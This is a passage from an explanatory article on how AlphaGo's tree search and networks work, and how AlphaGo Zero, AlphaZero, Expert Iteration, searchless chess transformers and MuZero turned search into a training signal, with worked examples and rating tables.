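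The value network, which was trained last, takes a position and predicts the winner. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

DeepMind then created 30 million new games and took only one position from each. In every game, the human-imitating policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play policy played both sides to the end. The network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move. The random move and the varied openings exposed it to a wider range of positions. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer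 memorising.

The value network's prediction is a number between −1 and +1, where 0 means each side is equally likely to win. It estimates who would win if the self-play policy played both sides, not who would win under perfect play. Having the self-play policy play many rollouts from each position would estimate the same thing, but a single pass through the value network was nearly as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation.

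### Which parts are model-free?

Learning to imitate human moves is supervised learning, because the network is shown the right answer and no reward is involved. The self-play stage uses REINFORCE, a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm. The value network's training is also model-free, because it fits predictions to the results of complete games.

These stages also required the rules of Go, but as the environment in which the games were played. Only the tree search used them as a model, returning to the same position to try different moves.

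Even when the policy network plays "without search", it benefits from small searches that the programmers built in, because some of its 48 input grids contain the results of a little look-ahead. One grid records how many empty neighbouring points a group would have after a given move. Another records whether a move would start a successful "ladder", a long forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. The program computes this by searching the sequence.

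The rules of Go are an incomplete model of the game, because they give the position after each move but don't predict which move the opponent will choose. AlphaGo's search therefore models the opponent as choosing moves the same way AlphaGo does, with the same networks.

### One simulation, step by step

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. For each move a in each position s of the tree, it stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have included the move, and Q(s, a) is the average result of those simulations for the player making the move. Each simulation has four stages.

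1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it leaves the tree. With the sum taken over all the legal moves b in the position, the score is

   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

2. **Expansion.** The program may add the position it has reached to the tree. If it does, the policy network evaluates the position once and supplies the priors for its moves.

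3. **Evaluation.** The value network predicts the result from this position, giving v. The rollout policy also plays a game from it to the end, giving z, which is +1 or −1. The program mixes the two: V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path to the root. It adds 1 to the visits of every move on the path and includes V in that move's average, reversing the sign wherever the opponent was choosing.

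The second term of the score is a bonus for moves that the search has not examined much. It starts in proportion to the prior, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and slowly grows while the search visits other moves. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts compared with the results so far.

For example, suppose that c = 1 and that a position has three legal moves.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
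|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.257 | 0.357 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 | 0.525 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.300 | 0.300 |

The 3 in each bonus is the square root of the total number of visits, which is 9. The second move has the highest score, so the next simulation follows it, although the policy network gave the first move twice the probability. Suppose the value network outputs 0.4 and the rollout ends in a win. With λ = 0.5, the evaluation is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The second move's mean becomes (3 × 0.30 + 0.7)/4 = 0.40.

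If the two moves' means then stay at 0.10 and 0.40, the second move gets the next eleven simulations as well. By then the first move's bonus has grown enough for the search to visit it once more. Because the policy network gave the third move a low probability, the search first tries it only after 24 visits in total, when it has the highest score.

The backup averages the results of the simulations, whereas the formula for perfect play takes the best result for the side to move. The average still approaches the right answer, because the search concentrates on the best moves for each side. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, a strong one that leaves AlphaGo at −0.8 and a weak one that leaves it at +0.6. If the search has tried both equally often, the move's average is −0.1, which is too favourable to AlphaGo. Once 98 of every 100 simulations go to the strong reply, the average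 is −0.77, close to the correct value of −0.8.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest mean value. A move can have a high mean after three lucky rollouts, but it can't collect thousands of visits unless its results stay good as the search continues. Planners tend to select moves whose values they overestimate, and choosing by visit count reduces this tendency. If the most visited move and the move with the highest mean differ, AlphaGo searches for longer. After the opponent replies, it keeps the part of the tree below the moves played and discards the rest. It resigns when its best move has a value below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of winning.

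The program that played the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used c = 5 and λ = 0.5. It added a position to the tree only after more than 40 simulations had reached it, which kept the number of slow policy network evaluations manageable. Because many rollouts could start from a position that the value network had evaluated only once, AlphaGo averaged the two kinds of evaluation separately and then mixed the averages. It also ran up to 40 simulations at the same time. To stop them from following the same path, each simulation recorded three losses for each move on its path and removed them when it finished.

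### Why the weaker policy was the better guide

AlphaGo played better with priors from the human-imitating policy than with priors from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy won more than 80 per cent of the games between them. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning trains the network to put its probability on the single best one.

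Under the selection formula, concentrated priors can keep a search from finding the best move. Suppose that the best move is B, but at first sight A looks slightly better. A policy that imitates people might give A a prior of 0.5 and B a prior of 0.3, because different players choose differently. A policy trained to win might give A 0.98 and B 0.01. Without search, both policies would play A. With c = 5 and a mean value of 0.1 for A, a search that uses the first set of priors tries B after one visit to A. With the second set, it takes about 120 visits. Positions near the root soon receive that many, but most positions deeper in the tree never do, so the search would never discover that B is better there.

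Unlike a policy that has to choose the move itself, a prior therefore only has to give good moves enough probability for the search to examine them early, since the search can reject the bad ones. The value network does not need a variety of candidate moves, and AlphaGo did better when that network learned from the stronger self-play policy's games than from the human-imitating policy's games. Silver and colleagues presumed that the human-imitating policy made the better prior because its moves were more varied, but they reported no experiment that tested this, such as using the self-play policy with its probabilities spread more evenly.

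### How much each component added

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different components removed and other Go programs, with the AlphaGo versions also playing each other. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or 79 per cent for a gap of 230 points. Each version of AlphaGo had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs), which ran the networks.

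| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, with no search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, had a rating of 1929. The policy network without search and the search without either network were each more than 400 points weaker. The policy network combined with a search that used rollouts reached 2416, almost 500 points above Crazy Stone, and adding the value network raised the rating to 2890.

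Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. How much a component adds depends on the others, so these numbers aren't fixed shares of AlphaGo's strength. The policy network added 959 points to a search that had only rollouts, but 522 to a search that had only the value network.

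Rollouts were more useful than the value network when the search used only one of them. With the policy network in place, the version with rollouts won 61 per cent of its games against the version with the value network. This is surprising because the value network predicted the results of human games more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts did. Silver and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other, because the value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a rollout plays weak moves but scores the final position exactly. This explains why mixing the two worked best, but not why rollouts were better on their own.

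The search "without either network" still used learned knowledge. Its priors came from a simple pattern-based policy, similar to the rollout policy, instead of the policy network. The gap between 1457 and 2890 therefore measures what deep networks added to a conventional Go program, not what learning added to pure search.

A single rating scale does not perfectly fit the results between individual programs. The policy network alone was rated 60 points above the search without networks, which predicts that it would win 59 per cent of their games, but it won 78 per cent. Zen was rated 371 points above the policy network, yet the policy network won every recorded game between them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate ran from 65 to 100 per cent, so they can't have played many games.

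More computation also made AlphaGo stronger, with diminishing returns. On a single machine, its rating rose from 2203 to 2890 when the search ran 40 simulations at a time instead of one. A distributed version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs reached 3140, and a larger one with more processors and 280 GPUs gained only another 28 points.

### The matches, and move 37

The distributed version played Fan Hui, a professional ranked 2 dan, in October 2015. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It made up for this by choosing positions more selectively and judging them more precisely.

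Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, was a much stronger opponent. They played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second countdown periods, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Quanta Magazine noted at the time that DeepMind had somewhat improved the system's details since publishing the paper, but had not changed its broad principles.

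The most famous move of the match was the 37th move of the second game, played by AlphaGo. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake, and Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play it. David Silver, who led the project, looked through the program's records after the game and, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), found that AlphaGo had assigned a probability of one in ten thousand to a human playing the move. Dean explains that this figure came from the policy network trained to imitate people, which means it was the move's prior.

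AlphaGo's policy network favoured a different move, but the selection formula shows how the search can arrive at one with such a low prior. With c = 5, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a score of 0.0005 times the square root of the number of visits so far. If its only rival has a prior of 0.5 and a mean value of 0.05, slightly better than even, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 19,000 visits. If the evaluations that follow average 0.2, the move keeps the highest score and overtakes its rival in visits after about another 19,000. If the rival's mean value were 0.3 instead, the search would first try the unlikely move only after about 370,000 visits. The search therefore tries an unlikely move sooner when the more obvious moves have low values.

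These figures only illustrate the mechanism. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* does not give the visit counts or values that led to the actual choice, and the settings may have changed since the match against Fan Hui. But AlphaGo could probably have reached such numbers, because the distributed version had 1,202 processors and a processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second.

Move 37 also shows why it matters that the prior only influences the search. Some earlier Go programs considered only the moves that a policy rated most probable, and such a program would have excluded move 37 from the start. AlphaGo's formula has no cut-off, so a legal move with any prior above zero will eventually get a visit if the search runs long enough. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis writes that AlphaGo considered only the most potentially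 fruitful paths, which is a fair summary of where most of the simulations went but not of every move the search could try.

Hassabis also says the move showed "incredible foresight", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The search need not have predicted any of those later positions. It would have been enough for the value network and the rollouts to favour the positions it reached a few moves after the shoulder hit. KataGo, a later Go program, provides some independent evidence that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

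### What the search tree reveals

The search tree records the calculation that produced the move. Silver and colleagues illustrated this with a position from one of the informal games against Fan Hui. For each candidate move, they showed the policy network's probability, the value network's direct evaluation of the resulting position, and the share of simulations that had followed the move. They also showed two averages from the tree below each move, one using only the value network and one using only rollouts. The sequence of moves with the most visits was AlphaGo's prediction of how both players would continue. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

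An observer can use these numbers to interpret a decision. If the prior is low and the visit count is high, as with move 37, the search outweighed the policy network's low initial rating. If the value network favours a move and the rollouts do not, the evaluation is uncertain. If a strong move has hardly any visits, AlphaGo passed over it without examining it closely. These interpretations are reliable because the visit counts determined the choice, whereas an explanation composed afterwards might not be reliable.

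DeepMind later released some of this information for the match against Lee. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) describes commentaries by Fan Hui and two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, on all five games. The commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments during play, but the commentators had to explain the reasons for them in terms a Go player would recognise, such as which stones were weak or which area was worth more.

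The tree does not show why the networks produced their outputs. In the worked example above, an observer can trace the second move's mean of 0.40 to four evaluations, and the last of those to a won rollout and a value estimate of 0.4. That estimate came from a network with about 4 million weights, and the tree does not show which features of the position produced it or whether those features justified it. Similarly, the tree can show that the search neglected a move because its prior was low, but not why the prior was low.

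An editorial in *Nature* accompanying the 2016 paper, quoted by Reason, warned that "a human can hardly check its working". This is a reasonable description of AlphaGo's networks, which replace much of the deeper search that would otherwise be needed. It is too pessimistic about the search itself, because anyone with the records and enough patience could repeat its steps. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how a network of about ten layers could stand in for a simulation that goes so deep into the game.

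## How did tree search become the networks' teacher?

AlphaGo's engineers trained its networks before adding the search, so nothing the search found during a game changed the networks. The version that beat Lee Sedol was a slight exception, because its value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including the search, had played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, took all its training data from games played with search. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as its own teacher.

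AlphaGo Zero's network starts from random weights and learns from no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also simplified the design. A single network replaces the separate policy and value networks, and outputs both the move probabilities p and a predicted result v. Its input is the current and recent positions of the stones, without AlphaGo's hand-built grids of extra facts. The search uses no rollouts and evaluates each new position with one pass through the network. The programmers still supplied the rules of Go, which the search uses as its model, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

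### One turn of the loop

Self-play, training and testing run at the same time on different machines, but the logic is easier to follow as a sequence:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The program converts the visit counts N into probabilities π(a), proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), and draws its move from them. For the first 30 moves the "temperature" τ is 1, so the probabilities equal the shares of visits. After that τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move.
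3. When the game ends, the program stores every position together with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
4. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, with both using search. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over as the player that generates the games.

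At the root of each search, the program mixes the network's priors with random noise, weighted 75% to the priors and 25% to the noise. A move with a prior of 0.001 that draws a noise value of 0.2 therefore enters the search with a prior of about 0.05. Without the noise, the search might never try a good move whose prior was too low, and training would never correct the error.

### The training target

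Training reduces the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third, with c = 0.0001, is a small penalty on large weights θ that helps keep the network from memorising its training data.

Take the position from the worked example of AlphaGo's search, in which three legal moves had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that 100 visits divide 20, 75 and 5. With τ = 1, the training target is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and the cross-entropy before training is

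−(0.20 ln 0.6 + 0.75 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1) = 1.12

If the network matched the target perfectly, the cross-entropy would fall to 0.69. It can't go lower because the target is spread over several moves. A small training step changes the raw score behind each probability in proportion to π − p, which here is −0.40, +0.45 and −0.05, so the second move's score rises and the other two fall.

If the network predicts a value of v = 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 when the player to move wins and 1.44 when that player loses. Over many similar positions, the average result is the prediction with the lowest error, so 0.2 is right if the player wins 60 per cent of them.

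Unlike REINFORCE, which AlphaGo used in its self-play stage, this loss gives the policy a separate target for each position, and the target does not depend on who won. The policy can therefore learn a good move from a lost game, provided that the search ranked it highly.

### Policy iteration

The loop approximates policy iteration, a classic planning algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to take the best action in each state according to those values.

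For example, suppose the rat in the earlier maze starts with a policy of turning left at every junction. Junction 2 is then worth 0 and junction 3 is worth 2. Junction 1 is also worth 0, because turning left there leads to junction 2. The improved policy is to turn right at all three junctions. Evaluating that policy gives junction 2 a value of 4 and junction 3 a value of 3, so the second improvement switches junction 1 back to left, for a reward of 4. Further rounds change nothing.

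Go has far too many positions for such a table, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps. It improves the policy by search, one position at a time. It uses the results of the games to evaluate the policy with search, since the search chose the moves. Training then compresses both into the network, which generalises them to positions that no game has reached. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw this cycle as a possible way to train systems that stay under human direction, which a later section examines.

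### The same idea in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber, working in London, developed the method independently and called it Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The "expert" is a tree search, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate it. Each improved apprentice then guides the next expert. They compared the search to slow, deliberate reasoning in people and the network to fast intuition. Their first version, which had only a policy network, appeared after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper was published.

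They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using a 9 × 9 board. One experiment showed why the share of visits makes a good target. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to predict the shares of visits for all moves. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally strong, the search divides its visits between them and the network is penalised only slightly for confusing them, so training concentrates on positions where the choice matters.

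Trained on more data, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, without doing any search itself. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the new expert won 97 per cent of its games against the old one with the same number of simulations. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since the old search won only 56 per cent of games against itself when given twice as many simulations as its opponent. In a separate comparison starting from the same network, Expert Iteration learned faster and more steadily than REINFORCE.

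Their final program won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move. They could not obtain a later, considerably stronger version of MoHex for a match. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as theirs.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved without human games

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's neural network chips, while the older version used 48.

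Part of this margin came from better network design. When DeepMind trained different designs on the same self-play games, a newer one with shortcuts between layers added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because the shared network was faster, but mainly because learning both tasks gave it a more general representation of the position.

A fairer test of self-play compares AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that DeepMind trained on human games. The human-trained network picked the human's move in 60.4 per cent of test positions from the KGS server, and it predicted both the moves and the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the player that used this network within the first 24 hours of training, so predicting people well is a different skill from playing well.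 The comparison still changes both the source and the form of the training data, because a human game record gives only the move played, while a search gives a probability for every move.

AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences for itself and later preferred variations that were new to professionals. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though human beginners study them early. Programmers had built ladders into the inputs of the original AlphaGo.

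A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then measured the following ratings, allowing five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it first trained on human games and kept the hand-built inputs and the rollouts. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, so these additions gave it no lasting advantage.

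The bottom row shows how much the network had learned from the search. The original AlphaGo's policy network had a rating of 1,517 when it played alone. AlphaGo Zero's network, also playing alone, came within 90 points of the full program that beat Fan Hui. Adding search still raised the new network's rating by another 2,130 points. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against AlphaGo Zero with search.

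### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separately trained network for each game. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) made three main changes. The value output predicts the average result, counting a draw as 0, because chess games are often drawn. The program no longer uses the symmetries of the Go board, and it drops the 400-game test, so the latest network always generates the games. Anthony and colleagues had also found such a test unnecessary in Hex.

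AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on chess, twelve hours on shogi and thirteen days on Go, with 5,000 chips generating games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57 per cent, or an advantage of only about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In shogi it won 91 per cent of its games against the champion program Elmo, and in Go it won 61 per cent against the three-day design of AlphaGo Zero.

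### When search improves a policy, and when it does not

The loop depends on the search giving better probabilities than the network. At a single position, this means that

Σ π(a) q(a) ≥ Σ p(a) q(a)

where q(a) is the true value of move a. Suppose the three moves in the example above are really worth 0.10, 0.35 and 0.20. A move drawn from the network's probabilities is then worth 0.185 on average, and a move drawn from the search's probabilities about 0.29.

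Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what the search is approximately computing. The shares of visits approach the probabilities y that maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

Here q(a) are the search's own value estimates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y has moved from the prior. Its weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of simulations N grows, so a short search stays near the prior and a long one relies mostly on the value estimates. For the three moves above, with the selection formula's constant set to 1, the exact solution is the same 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 after 100 simulations, and 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 after 10,000.

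If the values are correct, the exact solution is never worse than the prior. Keeping the prior unchanged is always an option and has a KL of zero, so any solution that scores higher must have a higher average value.

Visit counts only approximate this solution, and the approximation is poor when there are few simulations. After five simulations on the same three moves, the selection formula gives 2, 3 and 0 visits, or proportions of 0.40, 0.60 and 0, while the exact solution is 0.40, 0.51 and 0.09. The third move gets a target of zero because the search has not reached it. In the Atari game *Ms Pacman*, Grill and colleagues found that using the exact solution improved a small version of MuZero greatly at 5 simulations per step, but only slightly at 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target.

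A search can make the policy worse. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Without search, the network picks the third move 20% of the time, so its average value is 0.2. A search with two simulations tries only the first two moves, so whichever it plays is worth 0. Under AlphaGo's selection formula, the search first tries the third move on its fourth simulation. The visit counts are then 2, 1 and 1, and a move drawn in those proportions is worth 0.25 on average.

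Training on the result of the two-simulation search would push the good move's probability towards zero, so later searches would be even less likely to find it. Adding noise to the priors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and can also worsen a policy that was already right.

Danihelka and colleagues designed a search that does guarantee an improvement when the values are correct. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior. Picking the move with the highest total is then the same as drawing a move from the policy. The search examines the few moves with the highest totals, adds a bonus to each that rises with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. The bonus can replace the move drawn from the policy only with one of equal or higher value, so the average value cannot fall below the policy's.

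In the example, the search examines two moves, and the good move is one of them 49 per cent of the time. With a large enough bonus, the average value therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.49. For training, the method assigns the policy's average value to unexamined moves, so that their probabilities do not fall sharply just because the search did not examine them.

On a 9 × 9 Go board, standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the standard one. The flaw in visit counts therefore mattered little to AlphaGo Zero, which ran 1,600 simulations for at most 362 possible moves.

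Both guarantees assume that the values are right. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups as conditions for the improvement. Suppose the second move in the first example is really worth −0.3, but the value network estimates 0.35. The search still gives it three-quarters of the visits, and the average true value drops from −0.01 to about −0.2. Game results eventually correct the value network if the mistake loses games, but not if self-play never reaches the positions where the mistake matters.

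### Trading training for search

These programs use search both to produce training data and to choose moves in play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) studied the two uses separately in MuZero, across robot control, video games, puzzles and 9 × 9 Go. They found that planning helped most during learning, by supplying targets and generating data. If a network can learn enough of what search finds, a program might eventually need little search when it plays.

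Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had snapshots of them play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, ten times more computation in training made up for about fifteen times less in search. This held even for a tree with a single position, which means no look-ahead.

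A program is trained once but searches at every move. Suppose training takes T units of compute and all the searches the program will ever run take S. Training ten times as much uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute once S exceeds about 9.6T. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a program that will play millions of games, but not for one that will play only a few, which should search more instead.

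Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Hex on a 9 × 9 board is also small enough that the best of these agents match perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these too are small games. The result does not establish that the same trade-off holds in chess or full-sized Go.

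### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distil the search of a chess engine, Stockfish, into a network. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the 15 billion resulting values. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

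The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It could not have memorised its moves, because nearly every game soon reaches a new position. But its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical errors more severely than people do, and that the ratings for people and programs may not be on the same scale.

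They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose training follows AlphaZero's method:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A player that uses only the value network already looks one move ahead, because it evaluates the position after each legal move. Even so, a search of 400 simulations raised each program's rating by more than 400 points. The new transformer had a tournament rating of 2,299, which was 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. That gap was about as large as the gain from the short search.

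Because the transformer did not search, it could fail to finish a game it was winning. In a position with several winning moves, it rated them all at nearly 100 per cent and could wander from one winning plan to another. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The program that earned the grandmaster rating therefore did use a little search, but only in games it was already winning.

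A better-designed network can learn more from search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained networks on 500 million self-play games in which a search of 600 positions chose each move. They also changed how the network represents the relation between squares, since a bishop's most important square may be at the far end of a diagonal. Their largest network, playing from its policy alone, had a rating of 2,347, about 50 points above the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, and used a thirtieth of the computation per move.

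In some positions the learned judgement was better than a very deep search. In a game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero was behind but could build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent cannot break through. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a probability of 92.8 per cent to the only move that saves the draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as easily winning, and that evaluation lasted for more than 100 moves. A fortress is hard for a search because no single line of play proves that progress is impossible.

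Search still adds a great deal of playing strength across whole games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program in AlphaZero's style rated 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another recent model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long over each move.

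Puzzle scores don't reliably show how far the gap has closed. In the tournament above, the 270-million-parameter transformer solved 95.4 per cent of chess puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 per cent, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a training method that raised a searchless network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point without making it a stronger player. Solving a puzzle means finding one decisive solution, but a player can lose a game through a single error among dozens of otherwise sound moves.

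Progress in searchless play has also strengthened programs that search. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network to imitate Leela Chess Zero, then put it into the full Leela program, which uses search. Versions of Leela with such networks won several elite tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, which also searches. Stockfish remained ahead on one widely used rating list in April 2026, with 3,652 points to Leela's 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

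## What happens when the rules must be learned as well?

AlphaZero could look ahead because its programmers had supplied the rules of each game. Most problems come without such rules. For example, nobody can write down exactly what the traffic around a car will do next. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but learns the model that the search uses. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

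### Searching among hidden states

In place of the rules, MuZero has three functions, which are neural networks trained together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as a Go board or the last few video frames, into a hidden state. This is an array of numbers with no fixed meaning.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
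- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for a board position.

In symbols, with k counting the imagined steps:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The search follows the same stages as AlphaZero's. It applies h once, to the current situation. Whenever a simulation reaches an untried action, g produces a new hidden state and f supplies its priors and value. Atari games give rewards during play, so the backup includes them. With γ = 0.9, a path that has predicted rewards of 1 and then 0, and ends in a hidden state with a value of 5, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05.

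MuZero still receives the legal moves for the actual position, but nothing inside the tree checks whether an imagined move is legal or whether the game has already ended. The original dynamics function also predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent a roll of the dice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version that adds a separate step for chance events.

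### Training by unrolling

Suppose training draws a stored Go game and starts at move 40. The representation function encodes that position as a hidden state. The dynamics function then takes the next five moves the players made, one at a time, and produces five more hidden states without receiving the board again. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this unrolling the model.

Training now has six hidden states. For each one, it compares the predicted move probabilities with the shares of visits that the search recorded at that point in the game, and the predicted value with the game's result. It also compares predicted rewards with the rewards that followed. The loss adds up all these errors:

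l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The corrections pass back through all five steps, so g learns to produce hidden states that remain useful several moves later. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the board. Learning much of the rules still helps the network make better predictions, because a capture at move 42 can change both the best move at move 45 and the winner.

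An Atari game can last for thousands of steps, so training does not wait for the final score. The value target is the discounted sum of the next n real rewards, plus the search's estimate of the value n steps later.

### Results in games

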